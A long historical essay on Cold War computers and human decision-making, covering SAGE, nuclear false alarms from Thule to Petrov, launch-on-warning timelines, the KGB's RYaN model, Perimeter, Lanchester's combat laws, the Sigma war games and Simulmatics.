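The sharpest argument over who could refuse SAGE's orders was between the Army and the Air Force. The Army ran the antiaircraft guns and Nike missiles around American cities. In late 1955, planners at the Continental Air Defense Command, a joint headquarters under an Air Force general, began drafting a plan for SAGE to assign targets to individual Army batteries. Lieutenant General S. R. Mickelsen, who commanded the Army's antiaircraft forces, welcomed Air Force information about approaching aircraft but objected to detailed control, which he said would take control of the Army's weapons away from the people who fired them. He added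 that if an enemy jammed the radars or cut the communications, the batteries would have no adequate way to divide up the targets among themselves.

General Earle Partridge, the joint commander, replied that he could not permit two separate air defense systems. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were divided, and in June 1956 Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson decided that SAGE would control all the weapons, but its commands would reach the batteries through Missile Master, the Army's own control system.

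In McMullen's account, the two services were arguing mainly about whose officers would sit at the consoles, not about whether a computer should choose targets, since both were buying automated systems. But the computer did affect the outcome of such arguments, because a single machine with a picture of the whole sector made it practical for one headquarters to direct every battery. Officers at the batteries stood to lose a freedom that slow communications had given them. Wilson's compromise was slow to take effect. By the end of 1957 the services had not begun joint tests, and the two systems still sent data at different speeds.

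### Forty-six centers, then twenty-two

The Air Defense Command settled on 46 direction centers in December 1953 and expected the whole system to cost $1.128 billion. *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, a Harvard dissertation (Volmar 2019), dates a 46-center schedule to both 1953 and December 1955, but the documents McMullen cites support the earlier date. By March 1955 the plan was down to 32 direction centers and 8 combat centers. Planners had found that each computer could handle more radars than they had thought, so each sector could be larger. Costs and delays reduced the number further. In June 1956 Lincoln Laboratory admitted that the master program was nearly a year late.

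Volmar counts 22 installations that were built, three of them with a combat center attached. *The SAGE Story*, from MITRE, the corporation that took over SAGE's engineering, gives 24 direction centers and 3 combat centers. From 1958 the Air Force dropped lower-priority sites to pay for computers in deep underground bunkers, then suspended the bunker plan in late 1959. Workers had begun digging at only one bunker, in North Bay, Ontario. By the time it opened in 1963, five other centers had closed, each after four years or less. Most of the rest closed between 1966 and 1969, and six ran until 1983.

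Much of the system became pointless because the Soviet Union put its money into missiles, which SAGE could not stop, and the expected fleets of bombers never came. The centers were also easy targets. Earnest recalled that MIT had wanted them underground, but the Pentagon chose concrete blockhouses to save money. Many stood on bases of the Strategic Air Command, the bomber force that an attacker would hit first, because the air defense officers wanted the good facilities there.

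Estimates of SAGE's total cost vary widely. Edwards gave $4 billion to $12 billion in roughly 1960 dollars, Rozee's *The Air Force Goes Digital* (2015) gives $10 billion, and Volmar cites an estimate of $11 billion, with spending at $2 billion a year by 1962. These totals must cover more than the 1953 plan, which works out at about $25 million a center, nearly half of it for the pair of computers. A total of $11 billion spread over 22 centers is $500 million each. The larger totals presumably include radars, telephone lines, programming and years of operation, and perhaps weapons. In 1956 the Air Force told Congress that the telephone bill alone might reach $200 million a year, and a bulk rate later brought the estimate down to $148 million.

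### Did it work?

Early tests showed that a computer could follow aircraft and direct a fighter. *The SAGE Air Defense System* (Jacobs, 1986), a memoir by one of the engineers, dates the first live demonstration of an automatic interception to April 1951, when MIT used Whirlwind and a single radar. Aircraft then flew against a trial network on Cape Cod two afternoons a week from October 1953 to June 1954, and in December the network tracked 48 aircraft. These accounts record flights and tracks but give no figure for the share of bombers that the defenders would have stopped.

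The available figures for the share of attacking bombers that air defenses would stop are forecasts. In late 1950 some critics expected the manual system then under construction to stop between 5 and 30 percent. Scientists meeting at Lincoln Laboratory in the summer of 1952 estimated that existing and planned defenses could stop at most 20 percent, and hoped that a large program of new radars, automatic control and better weapons would raise this to 60 to 70 percent. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, told Congress in 1953 that a defense stopping 25 percent was highly capable, and that spending heavily to improve on it would take money from American bombers.

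In 1956 Lincoln Laboratory reported that the SAGE computer's memory was too small for the number of tracks it was supposed to handle, which worried the Air Force. According to McMullen's account of the debate that December, the first centers would follow 100 aircraft at once, instead of the specified 400, until IBM could supply a memory eight times as large. Some officers wanted to wait, but Partridge wanted the system running as soon as possible at any capacity because he thought even a degraded SAGE was far better than manual control.

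Edwards is the harshest critic of SAGE among the historians. In *The Closed World* (1996), he argues that SAGE would not have worked in a war because an enemy could easily have jammed it, and that the people running the tests fudged them to hide its flaws. He thinks it did work as industrial policy, by paying for a new computer industry, and as ideology, by giving a frightened public the impression of an active defense.

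The charge about jamming has good support. Mickelsen made it in 1955, although he had an interest in the argument. Earnest, who had no such interest by 1998, said that jamming would "kill the system in an instant". In his first week at Lincoln Laboratory, he had asked a colleague what they did when an enemy jammed the radars and was told that they shut down. The charge of fudged tests has less support. Edwards made it in general terms in both the book and the talk, without naming a test. Volmar accepts Edwards's general critique but finds several factual errors in his account of military computer systems.

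Jamming also matters to what the computers decided, because the officers who could refuse their output had almost no other source of information about the sky. Everett and colleagues wrote that if the computing system stopped, the sector would be without air defense. A computer that kept running on jammed radar would have been harder to deal with than one that stopped, because its screens would still have been full of symbols.

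The engineers and their sympathizers defend SAGE mostly by citing its technical legacy. The project produced reliable magnetic-core memory, computers that shared data over telephone lines, and screens that people could work with directly, and it trained a large part of the first generation of programmers. In *Rescuing Prometheus* (1998), the historian of technology Thomas Hughes asked whether SAGE could simply be labeled a failure. He granted that critics would point to its weakness against both bombers and missiles, but he compared the project to the Erie Canal, the leading engineering school of its day. He also credited SAGE with spreading its methods to air traffic control and airline reservations.

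None of this settles whether SAGE could defend a city. Volmar makes this objection to the whole literature, including Edwards, who conceded the industrial benefits. He points out that the Air Force did not pay for SAGE in order to train programmers, and that nobody could have predicted those benefits at the time. Historians also cannot easily measure SAGE by what its users required, because the Air Force never set such a standard. Earnest, who called SAGE "a marvelous technological solution to the wrong problem", similarly said that the specifications covered the equipment in detail but did not require the system to be able to stop any particular kind of bomber attack.

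Volmar's own explanation uses the "garbage can" model from organizational sociology. In this model, problems, solutions and people with something to sell circulate separately in an organization, and a decision happens when some of them meet. A solution may therefore come before the problem. MIT had a fast computer and was looking for a sponsor. The Air Force was under pressure to be seen defending the country, although many of its generals preferred to spend the money on bombers. SAGE let the government act without first settling which service and which commanders should control nuclear war.

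The Air Force's choice of SAGE fits this account fairly well. The Air Defense Command, which would have to use the system, preferred a rival from the University of Michigan that adapted British equipment and left control with more, smaller centers. The contractor's report *BUIC III System Analysis* (1968) credits the choice of SAGE to impressive results in the Cape Cod tests. But the Air Force dropped Michigan's system in May 1953, five months before the formal Cape Cod trials began, so only earlier demonstrations could have influenced the decision. Rozee argues that MIT won through its connections and salesmanship, and she quotes Valley, who ridiculed the idea that excellence alone had sold SAGE. Partridge, who then headed the Air Force's research command, wrote to the Air Defense Command that the Air Force had made the choice "for reasons which will not be enumerated here".

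## Did warning computers ever bring nuclear war close?

SAGE could not stop Soviet missiles, so the most a computer could do was warn that they were coming. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 30 minutes to arrive. With enough warning, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, could get its bombers into the air, and the president would have a few minutes to decide what to do. The warnings went to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command in Colorado, which passed them to SAC and the Pentagon. NORAD's computers reported attacks that were not happening several times, and the Soviet Union had at least one serious false alarm.

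### The moon over Thule, 1960

On October 5, 1960, the first big radar of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), at Thule in Greenland, set off a level-five alarm, then the highest, at NORAD's operations center. The radar had been in service for five days. According to Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the rising moon caused the alarm.

The radar scanned the sky with two fan-shaped beams, one above the other. A climbing missile would cross the lower beam and then the upper one, and the computer could calculate where it would land from the two crossings. The designers expected to detect missiles up to about 3,000 miles away, and an echo from that distance returns in about three hundredths of a second. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds. The radar had sent out many more pulses by then, and the computer presumably matched the echo to one of those, which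 would have placed the moon at the distance of a missile.

The moon took 20 minutes to move from the lower fan to the upper one, and the computer never predicted an impact point, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a once-secret study for the Defense Department by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, says SAC did too. Neither history mentions any order to the forces. Engineers then changed the equipment to keep moon echoes out of the computer, and later had to do much the same for satellites and for trucks driving near the radar reflectors.

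Popular accounts are more dramatic. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers poised on the runways. Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) reports that the warning came with a certainty of 99.9 percent, which may be what level five stood for. A program can calculate such a figure only by comparing missiles with the other causes its designers have thought of, and these did not include the moon.

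### Exercise data on the live display, 1979

By 1979 NORAD was combining reports from satellites and several kinds of radar in a group of computers called the 427M system. On November 9 a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack appeared on the live warning display. The system automatically sent the same warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the next few minutes in a report to President Jimmy Carter, which William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, forwarded with a covering note (Odom 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw that something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. The officers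 could check because some sensors sent them data directly, bypassing NORAD's computers. The Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference, a telephone conference with senior commanders, which judged the warning false in less than six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to make its own assessment.

Meanwhile ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command aircraft, without him aboard. IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, whereas Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated. Brown had a motive to reassure, but he was writing in secret to a president who could easily have checked, so his account is more likely.

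*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, reports that software simulating an attack was being used to test the 427M computers when its output reached the live display. Newspapers had wrongly reported that somebody loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. Brown banned connecting test computers to the main system without advance warning. NORAD then built a separate test center for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO).

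The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read about the alarm in the American press and wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The US government replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable.

### Twos in place of zeros, 1980

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to show that the lines worked. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980 a 46-cent integrated circuit began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

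*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified documents, puts the first false warning at 2:25 a.m. Washington time on June 3. SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. At 2:27 SAC's duty controller ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD, whose sensors showed nothing, gave the all clear a minute later. SAC's screen went blank, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Then the screen showed 2,020 ICBMs. At 2:37 the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles and, soon afterwards, 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed.

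The Pentagon's duty officer opened a routine conference at 2:39 and raised it to a Threat Assessment Conference at 2:49. The higher level automatically called for precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. NORAD issued its formal "no" at 2:54, and the conference ended at 2:57.

By then every command post had recognized the numbers as false, and had done so within minutes, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of two senators who investigated for the Armed Services Committee. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The senators explained the higher conference as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The 2023 reconstruction calls this explanation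 too generous, and that seems right, since officers who knew the alarm was false still took a step that launched an aircraft.

The order to start engines was the closest thing to a machine's decision that night. According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of an attack. If so, he had no authority to refuse, and the number on the screen effectively determined what he did. The reconstruction interprets the documents as giving him discretion, in which case he made the decision himself. Starting the engines was a small step and easy to reverse. SAC later told its duty officers that under most conditions they should first compare NORAD's data with data taken directly from the sensors.

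NORAD's technicians then set the computers up as they had been on June 3 to try to reproduce the fault. It recurred on the afternoon of June 6, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again, although everyone now knew that the system could produce false numbers. GAO counted a second Threat Assessment Conference that day, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that afternoon, puts the response below that level. The routine conference ended within four minutes, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert.

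Brown gave Carter three causes in the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980): the circuit had failed, error checking was weak, and NORAD's crew could not see what they were sending out. Their display was correct while SAC's was false. The messages carried simple checks, but the computers removed and restored these along the way, so a number that changed while its check was off could go out with a new, valid check.

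The remedy was a cyclic redundancy code. In simplified form, the sender divides the message by a fixed number and attaches the remainder, and the receiver repeats the division. If the fixed number is 7, a message of 000 has a remainder of 0. If a fault changes the message to 200 in transit, the receiver gets a remainder of 4 and rejects it. NORAD also installed alarms that sounded whenever a warning went out, and removed the missile count from the test message. Experts never found out why the circuit failed, and the system had 552 similar circuit boards. According to the reconstruction, a chip that inserted twos also does not explain the readings of 9,000 missiles on May 28 and six on June 6.

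GAO blamed the 427M system's delays and limits on divided management and on an order from the Joint Chiefs and the Air Force for NORAD to use standard military computers, which were too small for the job. It also judged that better procedures and software checks would have prevented the 1979 and 1980 alarms.

The most famous anecdote probably mixes the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. According to Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979. But a box in Borenstein's *My life as a NATO collaborator* (1989) puts the November alarm in the morning, when Brzezinski would probably have been awake. The June alarm came at about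 the hour in Gates's story and lasted about half an hour, and 2,200 is the sort of number the faulty circuit produced. However, Gates's story ends with exercise tapes, which caused the November alarm.

### Sunlight over Montana, 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. He normally worked on the system's software, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), and the military had put the system into service before it was ready. The computer reported an American ICBM launch, then four more.

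Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think, in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, that the satellite detected sunlight. Its designers had chosen an orbit from which it viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, so that the atmosphere would absorb the sun's reflected glare. But near the equinox the sun, the satellite and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana could line up. If there were high clouds over Montana that day, they would have reflected sunlight towards the satellite, and to an infrared sensor this would have looked like the hot gas of a rocket.

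The alarm may have gone automatically to the General Staff, because Petrov remembered them calling him for information. He relied mostly on his judgment in deciding that it was false, reasoning that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. Physics Today adds that he distrusted the satellites and that the ground radars showed nothing. But the radars could see missiles only in about the last 15 minutes of flight, so the lack of a radar detection would have proved little for the first 15 minutes.

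He believed officials tried to make him the scapegoat in the investigation that followed. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the Atlantic as a backup, so that the same reflected sunlight could not trigger false alarms from both satellites. Engineers also added filters for these reflections.

Several levels of command stood between Petrov and any launch, and other officers would have seen that the radars had picked up nothing. Soviet planning in those years also relied mainly on absorbing an attack and then retaliating. The satellites were mainly meant to prompt a preliminary order that would ready the missiles, and the launch itself would wait until warheads had exploded on Soviet territory. Still, Petrov corrected the computer's error before it could mislead anyone above him, at a time when relations with the United States were very bad.

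### Launch on warning, minute by minute

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack and before any warhead lands. It appeals to planners because missiles still in their silos may not survive. Bombers don't force the same choice because SAC could send them up on an ambiguous warning and recall them, as Wainstein and colleagues point out, whereas missiles can't be recalled. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his views, nuclear command analyst Bruce Blair thinks safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when launching under attack became part of American war planning.

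The table gives a timeline of an ICBM attack on the United States. The satellite and radar times come from Wainstein and colleagues, the assessment time from the 1979 alarm, and the president's three to seven minutes from Gates. Two figures are assumptions: two minutes to reach and brief the president after the radars confirm the attack, and five minutes for an order to reach the crews and their missiles to launch.

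| Minutes after launch | What happens | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Soviet missiles leave their silos | 30 |
| 3 | Satellites report them | 27 |
| 9–11 | NORAD finishes its first assessment | 19–21 |
| 15 | Radars in the north confirm the attack | 15 |
| 17 | The president hears the report | 13 |
| 20–24 | The president decides | 6–10 |
| 25 | Last moment to send a launch order | 5 |
| 30 | The first warheads land | 0 |

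Any extra check has to fit into a margin of one to five minutes. On June 3, 1980, NORAD's formal "no" came 29 minutes after the first false reading. If the satellites had made that report three minutes after a launch, the "no" would have come at minute 32, when real warheads would already have landed. A president who meant to wait for the first explosions could have used all of that time, but one who meant to fire before them would have had to rely on the calls between command posts, which gave the right answer within minutes.

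Missiles from submarines near the coast leave even less time. At four in the morning on October 3, 1979, the Pentagon put Odom on a conference call because a West Coast radar had reported a submarine-launched missile that would land off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (the SIOP was the American nuclear war plan), Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that it was chilling to hear NORAD express "high confidence" and to wonder what to do with the four or five minutes left. The Pentagon's duty officer considered a more urgent conference that would have included Brzezinski and Brown, but held back because no second radar had confirmed the track. The radar had picked up a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

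The president has the legal authority to refuse throughout, but with so little time would have to base any refusal on the same computers that produced the warning. Borenstein, a computer scientist who advised a NATO working group, argued that if people press the button whenever the computer advises it, the system is almost as automatic as it would be without them.

### The Soviet model of an American first strike

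The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, also used a computer to judge how likely the United States was to attack. In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), KGB chairman Yuri Andropov told his officers that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. The effort to collect this intelligence was called Operation RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that advises the White House, described the computer model in a top-secret 1990 review. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that the National Security Archive obtained the review after a 12-year fight.

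According to the review, the model used about 40,000 weighted items of data on the military, economic and political factors that the KGB thought had decided the Second World War. It fixed American strength at 100 and scored Soviet strength relative to that. The KGB considered 60 safe and 70 comfortable. At 40 the Soviet Union would have been dangerously inferior, and below that the KGB was to tell the political leaders that it could not guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

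The model was similar to the "victory index" that American officials had failed to construct for Vietnam, but more elaborate, and it also depended on weights that somebody had to choose. It assumed that the United States would attack once it was strong enough. A boom in American industry could lower the Soviet score even if the United States had not moved a missile. Andropov had asked for a way to detect preparations for an attack, which the model could not do.

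The scores went to the leadership, but their influence is hard to establish. No known Soviet order followed from a particular score, and the most likely effect was to make Andropov's existing fear seem based on measurement. Documents from the National Security Archive show that senior figures feared a Western first strike "to varying degrees". Other documents suggest that some leaders were exaggerating the danger to keep new American missiles out of Western Europe, a possibility that the CIA's acting director raised at the time. The review concluded that the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger" in 1983 without meaning to, but it drew on more evidence than the model. During a NATO nuclear exercise that November, Soviet forces stopped flying for a week and kept armed fighters on alert in East Germany, according to *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War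 Scare with Soviets*.

### Perimeter

Soviet leaders also feared that an American strike might kill them before they could order retaliation, so they had Perimeter built. Popular accounts often describe it as a machine that would have destroyed the United States without human involvement, like the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*.

The National Security Archive, drawing on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, describes a semi-automatic Soviet system that required people to start a launch. Under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and no contact with the political or military leaders, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets. These would fly over the country and automatically transmit launch orders to the ICBMs in their silos.

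It is less clear whether the officers had a real chance to refuse. Cut off from their superiors, they would have had little information beyond what the system provided, and Blair was uneasy that it left launch orders to so few people with so much automation. Perimeter may have stayed in operation into the early 1990s. How its crews trained, and how much choice they had, will remain uncertain until Russia opens the records.

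### Did the human checks work?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war in June 1980. They found that the machines had produced false information, but people had recognized it and prevented anything irrevocable. Brown had told Carter the same about 1979. Forden and colleagues report that Russian experts also said this about a 1995 alarm, when Russia's warning system reacted to a Norwegian rocket. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy still cites the senators' findings to dispute claims that the American alarms were near misses.

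This is largely right about the June alarms. The next step after a Threat Assessment Conference was a Missile Attack Conference, which would have brought in the president, and nobody had ever convened one. The Press (1980) quoted the Soviet news agency Tass as saying that the world had been "on the brink of a nuclear war" for several minutes, but Tass had an obvious interest in saying so.

Surviving four false alarms shows little about how safe the system was. If each serious alarm had a one in ten chance of ending in war, the world would still get through four of them about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). If the chance were one in a hundred, it would get through about 96 times in 100. Survival is likely in both cases, so it is weak evidence for either, even though one risk is ten times the other. It doesn't show that the danger was high, either. To judge the danger, one has to look at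 how the checks worked and when they might have failed.

Officers recognized the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 because they had a second source of information and a reason to doubt the first. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that tensions were low in November 1979, which made people skeptical from the start. The National Security Archive summarizes the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis, the sensors might have shown real launches, and officers might have been readier to believe the worst. GAO (1985) told Congress that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

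The false alarms also made a real warning harder to recognize. In the 18 months to June 1980, the command posts held 147 conferences on possible threats to North America, about eight a month, in addition to about 3,700 routine ones. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, was disturbed by how complacent officials had become. Unlike most critics, Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same controllers would have recognized a real attack if false data had preceded it.

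## Did war games and simulations tell commanders what to do?

Officials who used war games and simulations had weeks or months to consider the results, while an officer watching a warning display had minutes to act. Nothing happened until one of the officials gave an order, so they could always reject a result. Rejecting it for a good reason was harder, because they had to know which assumptions had produced it.

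### Players, plans and programs

In a war game, people play the opposing sides. RAND's Social Science Division began applying war gaming to foreign policy in about 1954, under the sociologist Herbert Goldhamer. *Models, Simulations, and Games* (Shubik and Brewer, 1972), a RAND survey of military gaming, calls this type of game free-form. Teams start from a written scenario, and referees judge the result of each move. If the game uses a computer at all, it is usually just for bookkeeping.

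Goldhamer and Speier (1959), in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, recommended political games for teaching, for trying out a strategy before real events tested it, and for finding problems that needed research. Bloomfield (1959), in *Political Gaming*, a talk at the Army War College, said that people still raised their eyebrows at grown men playing such games, although the advanced military schools had begun to try them.

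The Air Force's Air Battle Model, from the 1950s, was a war game scored by computer. Planners laid out both sides' forces in great detail beforehand, and the computer calculated what happened when the two sides tried to carry out their plans. According to *Developments in Air Targeting*, an article in the CIA's journal for intelligence officers, the model showed how far each side had carried out its plans at a given point in the simulated war. A staff could use it to compare two plans, but had to write both first. The results also depended on what intelligence officers had said about the enemy, so those officers could appear to be helping to set strategy.

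The press had made grander claims for an earlier machine. The Saturday Evening Post's *Now They Can Pretest Wars* (1951) presented the "Dynamic Air War Game", which Air Force general Leighton Davis had developed, as able to determine the outcome of a particular war. It also mentioned the machine's importance for training Air Force leaders, a much more plausible use. The article appeared six months after MacArthur's dismissal, so it may have contributed to the story that a computer had overruled him.

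TEMPER, a simulation of the whole Cold War, had no players. Raytheon, a defense contractor, started the project with its own money and continued it under a Pentagon contract for the Joint War Games Agency, the gaming office of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to Raytheon's *TEMPER* (1965), the program combined 117 countries into as many as 39 "Nation-Groups", with room for an Eastern, a Western and a neutral group in each of 13 regions. Each group had figures for its economy, armed forces and attitudes, and the starting figures described the world on January 1, 1961.

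A run moved forward one week at a time, usually for ten simulated years. The program compared the world as each group perceived it with the world the group wanted, then changed the group's behavior to narrow the gap. Separate routines simulated weapons purchases, trade, changes in the strength of alliances and limited wars, and one called KULTUR calculated motives.

The designers assumed that each group's population was united. They left out subversion and internal dissent, except where a user could represent them by how he drew the groups. When Raytheon issued this description in August 1965, American troops were already fighting in South Vietnam, in a war that had begun largely as an insurgency.

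Raytheon offered TEMPER as a way to gain insight by changing a figure and watching what followed. The company admitted that its volume on how to set up and play a game fell far short of a handbook, for lack of gaming experience, time and money. *TEMPER as a Model of International Relations* (Pool, White and colleagues, 1966), written for the Joint War Games Agency, then examined how far the model's assumptions had been validated and whether it was relevant to American decisions. No known decision followed from a TEMPER run.

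### How assumptions pick the winner

A much simpler model, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1914, shows how much a result can depend on what people put in. He assumed that every unit can fire at any enemy unit and switches to a new target once it has destroyed the old one. Each side then loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units still firing.

Suppose Blue has *B* units, Red has *R*, and each Red unit is *E* times as effective as a Blue one. In a short time Blue loses *cER* units and Red loses *cB*, where *c* is a small number. *B*² therefore falls by about 2*B* × *cER*, and *ER*² falls by about 2*ER* × *cB*. These amounts are equal, so *B*² − *ER*² stays constant during the battle. This is Lanchester's square law, under which a side's fighting strength is the effectiveness of its units times the square of their number.

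If Blue starts with 1,000 units and Red with 800, and each Red unit is 1.5 times as effective as a Blue unit, the difference is 1,000,000 − 1.5 × 640,000 = 40,000. When Red has no units left, *B*² must still be 40,000, so Blue wins with 200 units left. If each Red unit is twice as effective, the difference is 1,000,000 − 1,280,000 = −280,000. Blue runs out first, leaving 2*R*² equal to 280,000, so Red wins with about 374 units left.

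A force's size counts twice because the larger side does more damage and also spreads the damage it takes over more units. In the first case, if a Blue unit destroys one Red unit every 100 minutes, Blue loses 12 units in the first minute and Red loses 10. But Blue has lost 1.2 percent of its force and Red 1.25 percent, so Red is shrinking proportionally faster.

The two sides are equal when *E* is 1,000,000 / 640,000, or about 1.56. An analyst who estimated Red's effectiveness at 1.5 would report a Blue victory, and one who estimated it at 1.6 would report a Blue defeat. Before a war, nobody can measure the fighting value of a tank and its crew that precisely.

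Lanchester also proposed a linear law for units that fire into an area without knowing when they have hit anything. Under this law, a side's strength is its effectiveness times its number of units, with no squaring. The table gives the winner of the same battle under each law and how many of its units survive.

| Red's effectiveness | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Blue, 482 | Blue, 40 |
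| 1.5 | Blue, 200 | Red, 133 |
| 2 | Red, 374 | Red, 300 |

In the middle row the forces and weapons are identical, and the choice of law alone changes the winner.

The Pentagon's large models differed in this way. GAO's *Models, Data, and War* (1980) compared four that planners used, or were about to use, to study a war in Europe. One applied the linear law to missiles shooting at attack aircraft, and another applied an approximation of the square law. GAO wrote that it did not know which was correct. A third model, IDAGAM, took its casualty rates from 37 battles of the Second World War and Korea. Fifteen of these were on Okinawa and only two were in France, though the model simulated a tank war in Germany.

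J. H. Engel found that Lanchester's theory closely fit the American capture of Iwo Jima in 1945, but he estimated the effectiveness figures from the battle itself, which planners can't do for a future war.

### The Sigma games

In a free-form game, referees use their judgment instead of Lanchester's formula. The Joint War Games Agency ran such a game, Sigma I-64, from April 6 to 9, 1964, to test the strategies the United States was considering for an escalating war in Vietnam. According to the agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964), the game had two moves and three teams of about 15 players each, from the government, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies.

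The strategies failed. According to War on the Rocks, a website on defense policy, the game's director thought North Vietnam could probably absorb any punishment South Vietnam could inflict by air and by commando raid, and still keep up the pressure in the South. The final report added that the plan would need strong backing from Congress and the American public.

Senior officials must have known about this. The Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), which announces an event about the Sigma series, names three participants: McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser; General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force; and General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs. A second game followed in September 1964.

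The United States continued to escalate. In August, after clashes between American and North Vietnamese ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, Congress passed a resolution that gave President Johnson the kind of backing the report had called for, though any administration preparing for war would have wanted such backing. In March 1965 the United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam and sent ground troops to South Vietnam. The American bombing was far heavier than the South Vietnamese raids that the director had dismissed, so an official who favored bombing could say that April's game had not tested it on that scale. In a 1966 game, the American team and the referees were still arguing about when or how bombing might bring North Vietnam to negotiate.

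The Hoover Institution calls the games a "chillingly accurate forecast". The forecast was accurate, but it came from the players and referees. A referee who ruled that North Vietnam could withstand an attack was giving his opinion, and other referees might have ruled the other way. Shubik and Brewer (1971), in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, report the common objection that free-form games are unscientific because nobody can repeat them. People are also less likely to hold an event sixty years later about a game that failed to predict anything.

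Officials could also set aside other kinds of evidence. According to the Hoover Institution, a speaker named Elliott said at the event that RAND researchers had briefed John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, on findings from their research in Vietnam in 1964. McNaughton couldn't believe the findings and replied that if the researchers were right, "we are fighting on the wrong side of this war".

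### Simulating the voters of 1960

Ithiel de Sola Pool, the MIT political scientist who led the evaluation of TEMPER, had already helped build a more famous simulation. He chaired the research board of the Simulmatics Corporation, which started work in early 1959 and sold its services to John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign.

Jill Lepore's history of the project, *All the King's Data* (2020), describes how the company's scientists collected election returns and opinion polls going back to 1952. They sorted voters into 480 types and issues into 52 clusters, which makes nearly 25,000 combinations. The computer was meant to estimate how each type of voter would react to something a candidate might do. The scientists could look up what people of a given type had told pollsters, but they had to supply the rule that turned an old opinion into a vote in 1960.

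The best documented advice concerned Kennedy's Catholicism. Robert Kennedy, his brother and campaign manager, wanted to know whether to play the issue down or confront it. Chicago Boyz's blog post *Summer Rerun* (2018) quotes the company's answer that Kennedy had already lost most of the votes an openly bitter campaign about religion would cost him, because many Protestants had defected. He therefore had little left to lose by confronting the issue.

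Kennedy did confront the religious issue, most famously before Protestant ministers in Houston that September. But he had already talked about his religion during the West Virginia primary in the spring, so Simulmatics can't have given him the idea. At most, it gave his campaign a reason to think that raising the issue again would be safe. In the four-role scheme, its advice was a recommendation, which Kennedy was free to ignore.

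Later claims went much further. The Computer History Museum's *The People Machine* recounts that when the public learned of the "People Machine" after Kennedy's victory, the reaction was almost entirely hostile, and people thought it an unfair and perhaps sinister advantage. Sixty years later, Slashdot's *Long Before Cambridge Analytica, Simulmatics Linked Data and Politics*, summarizing an NPR story, still credited Simulmatics with technology that helped Kennedy win.

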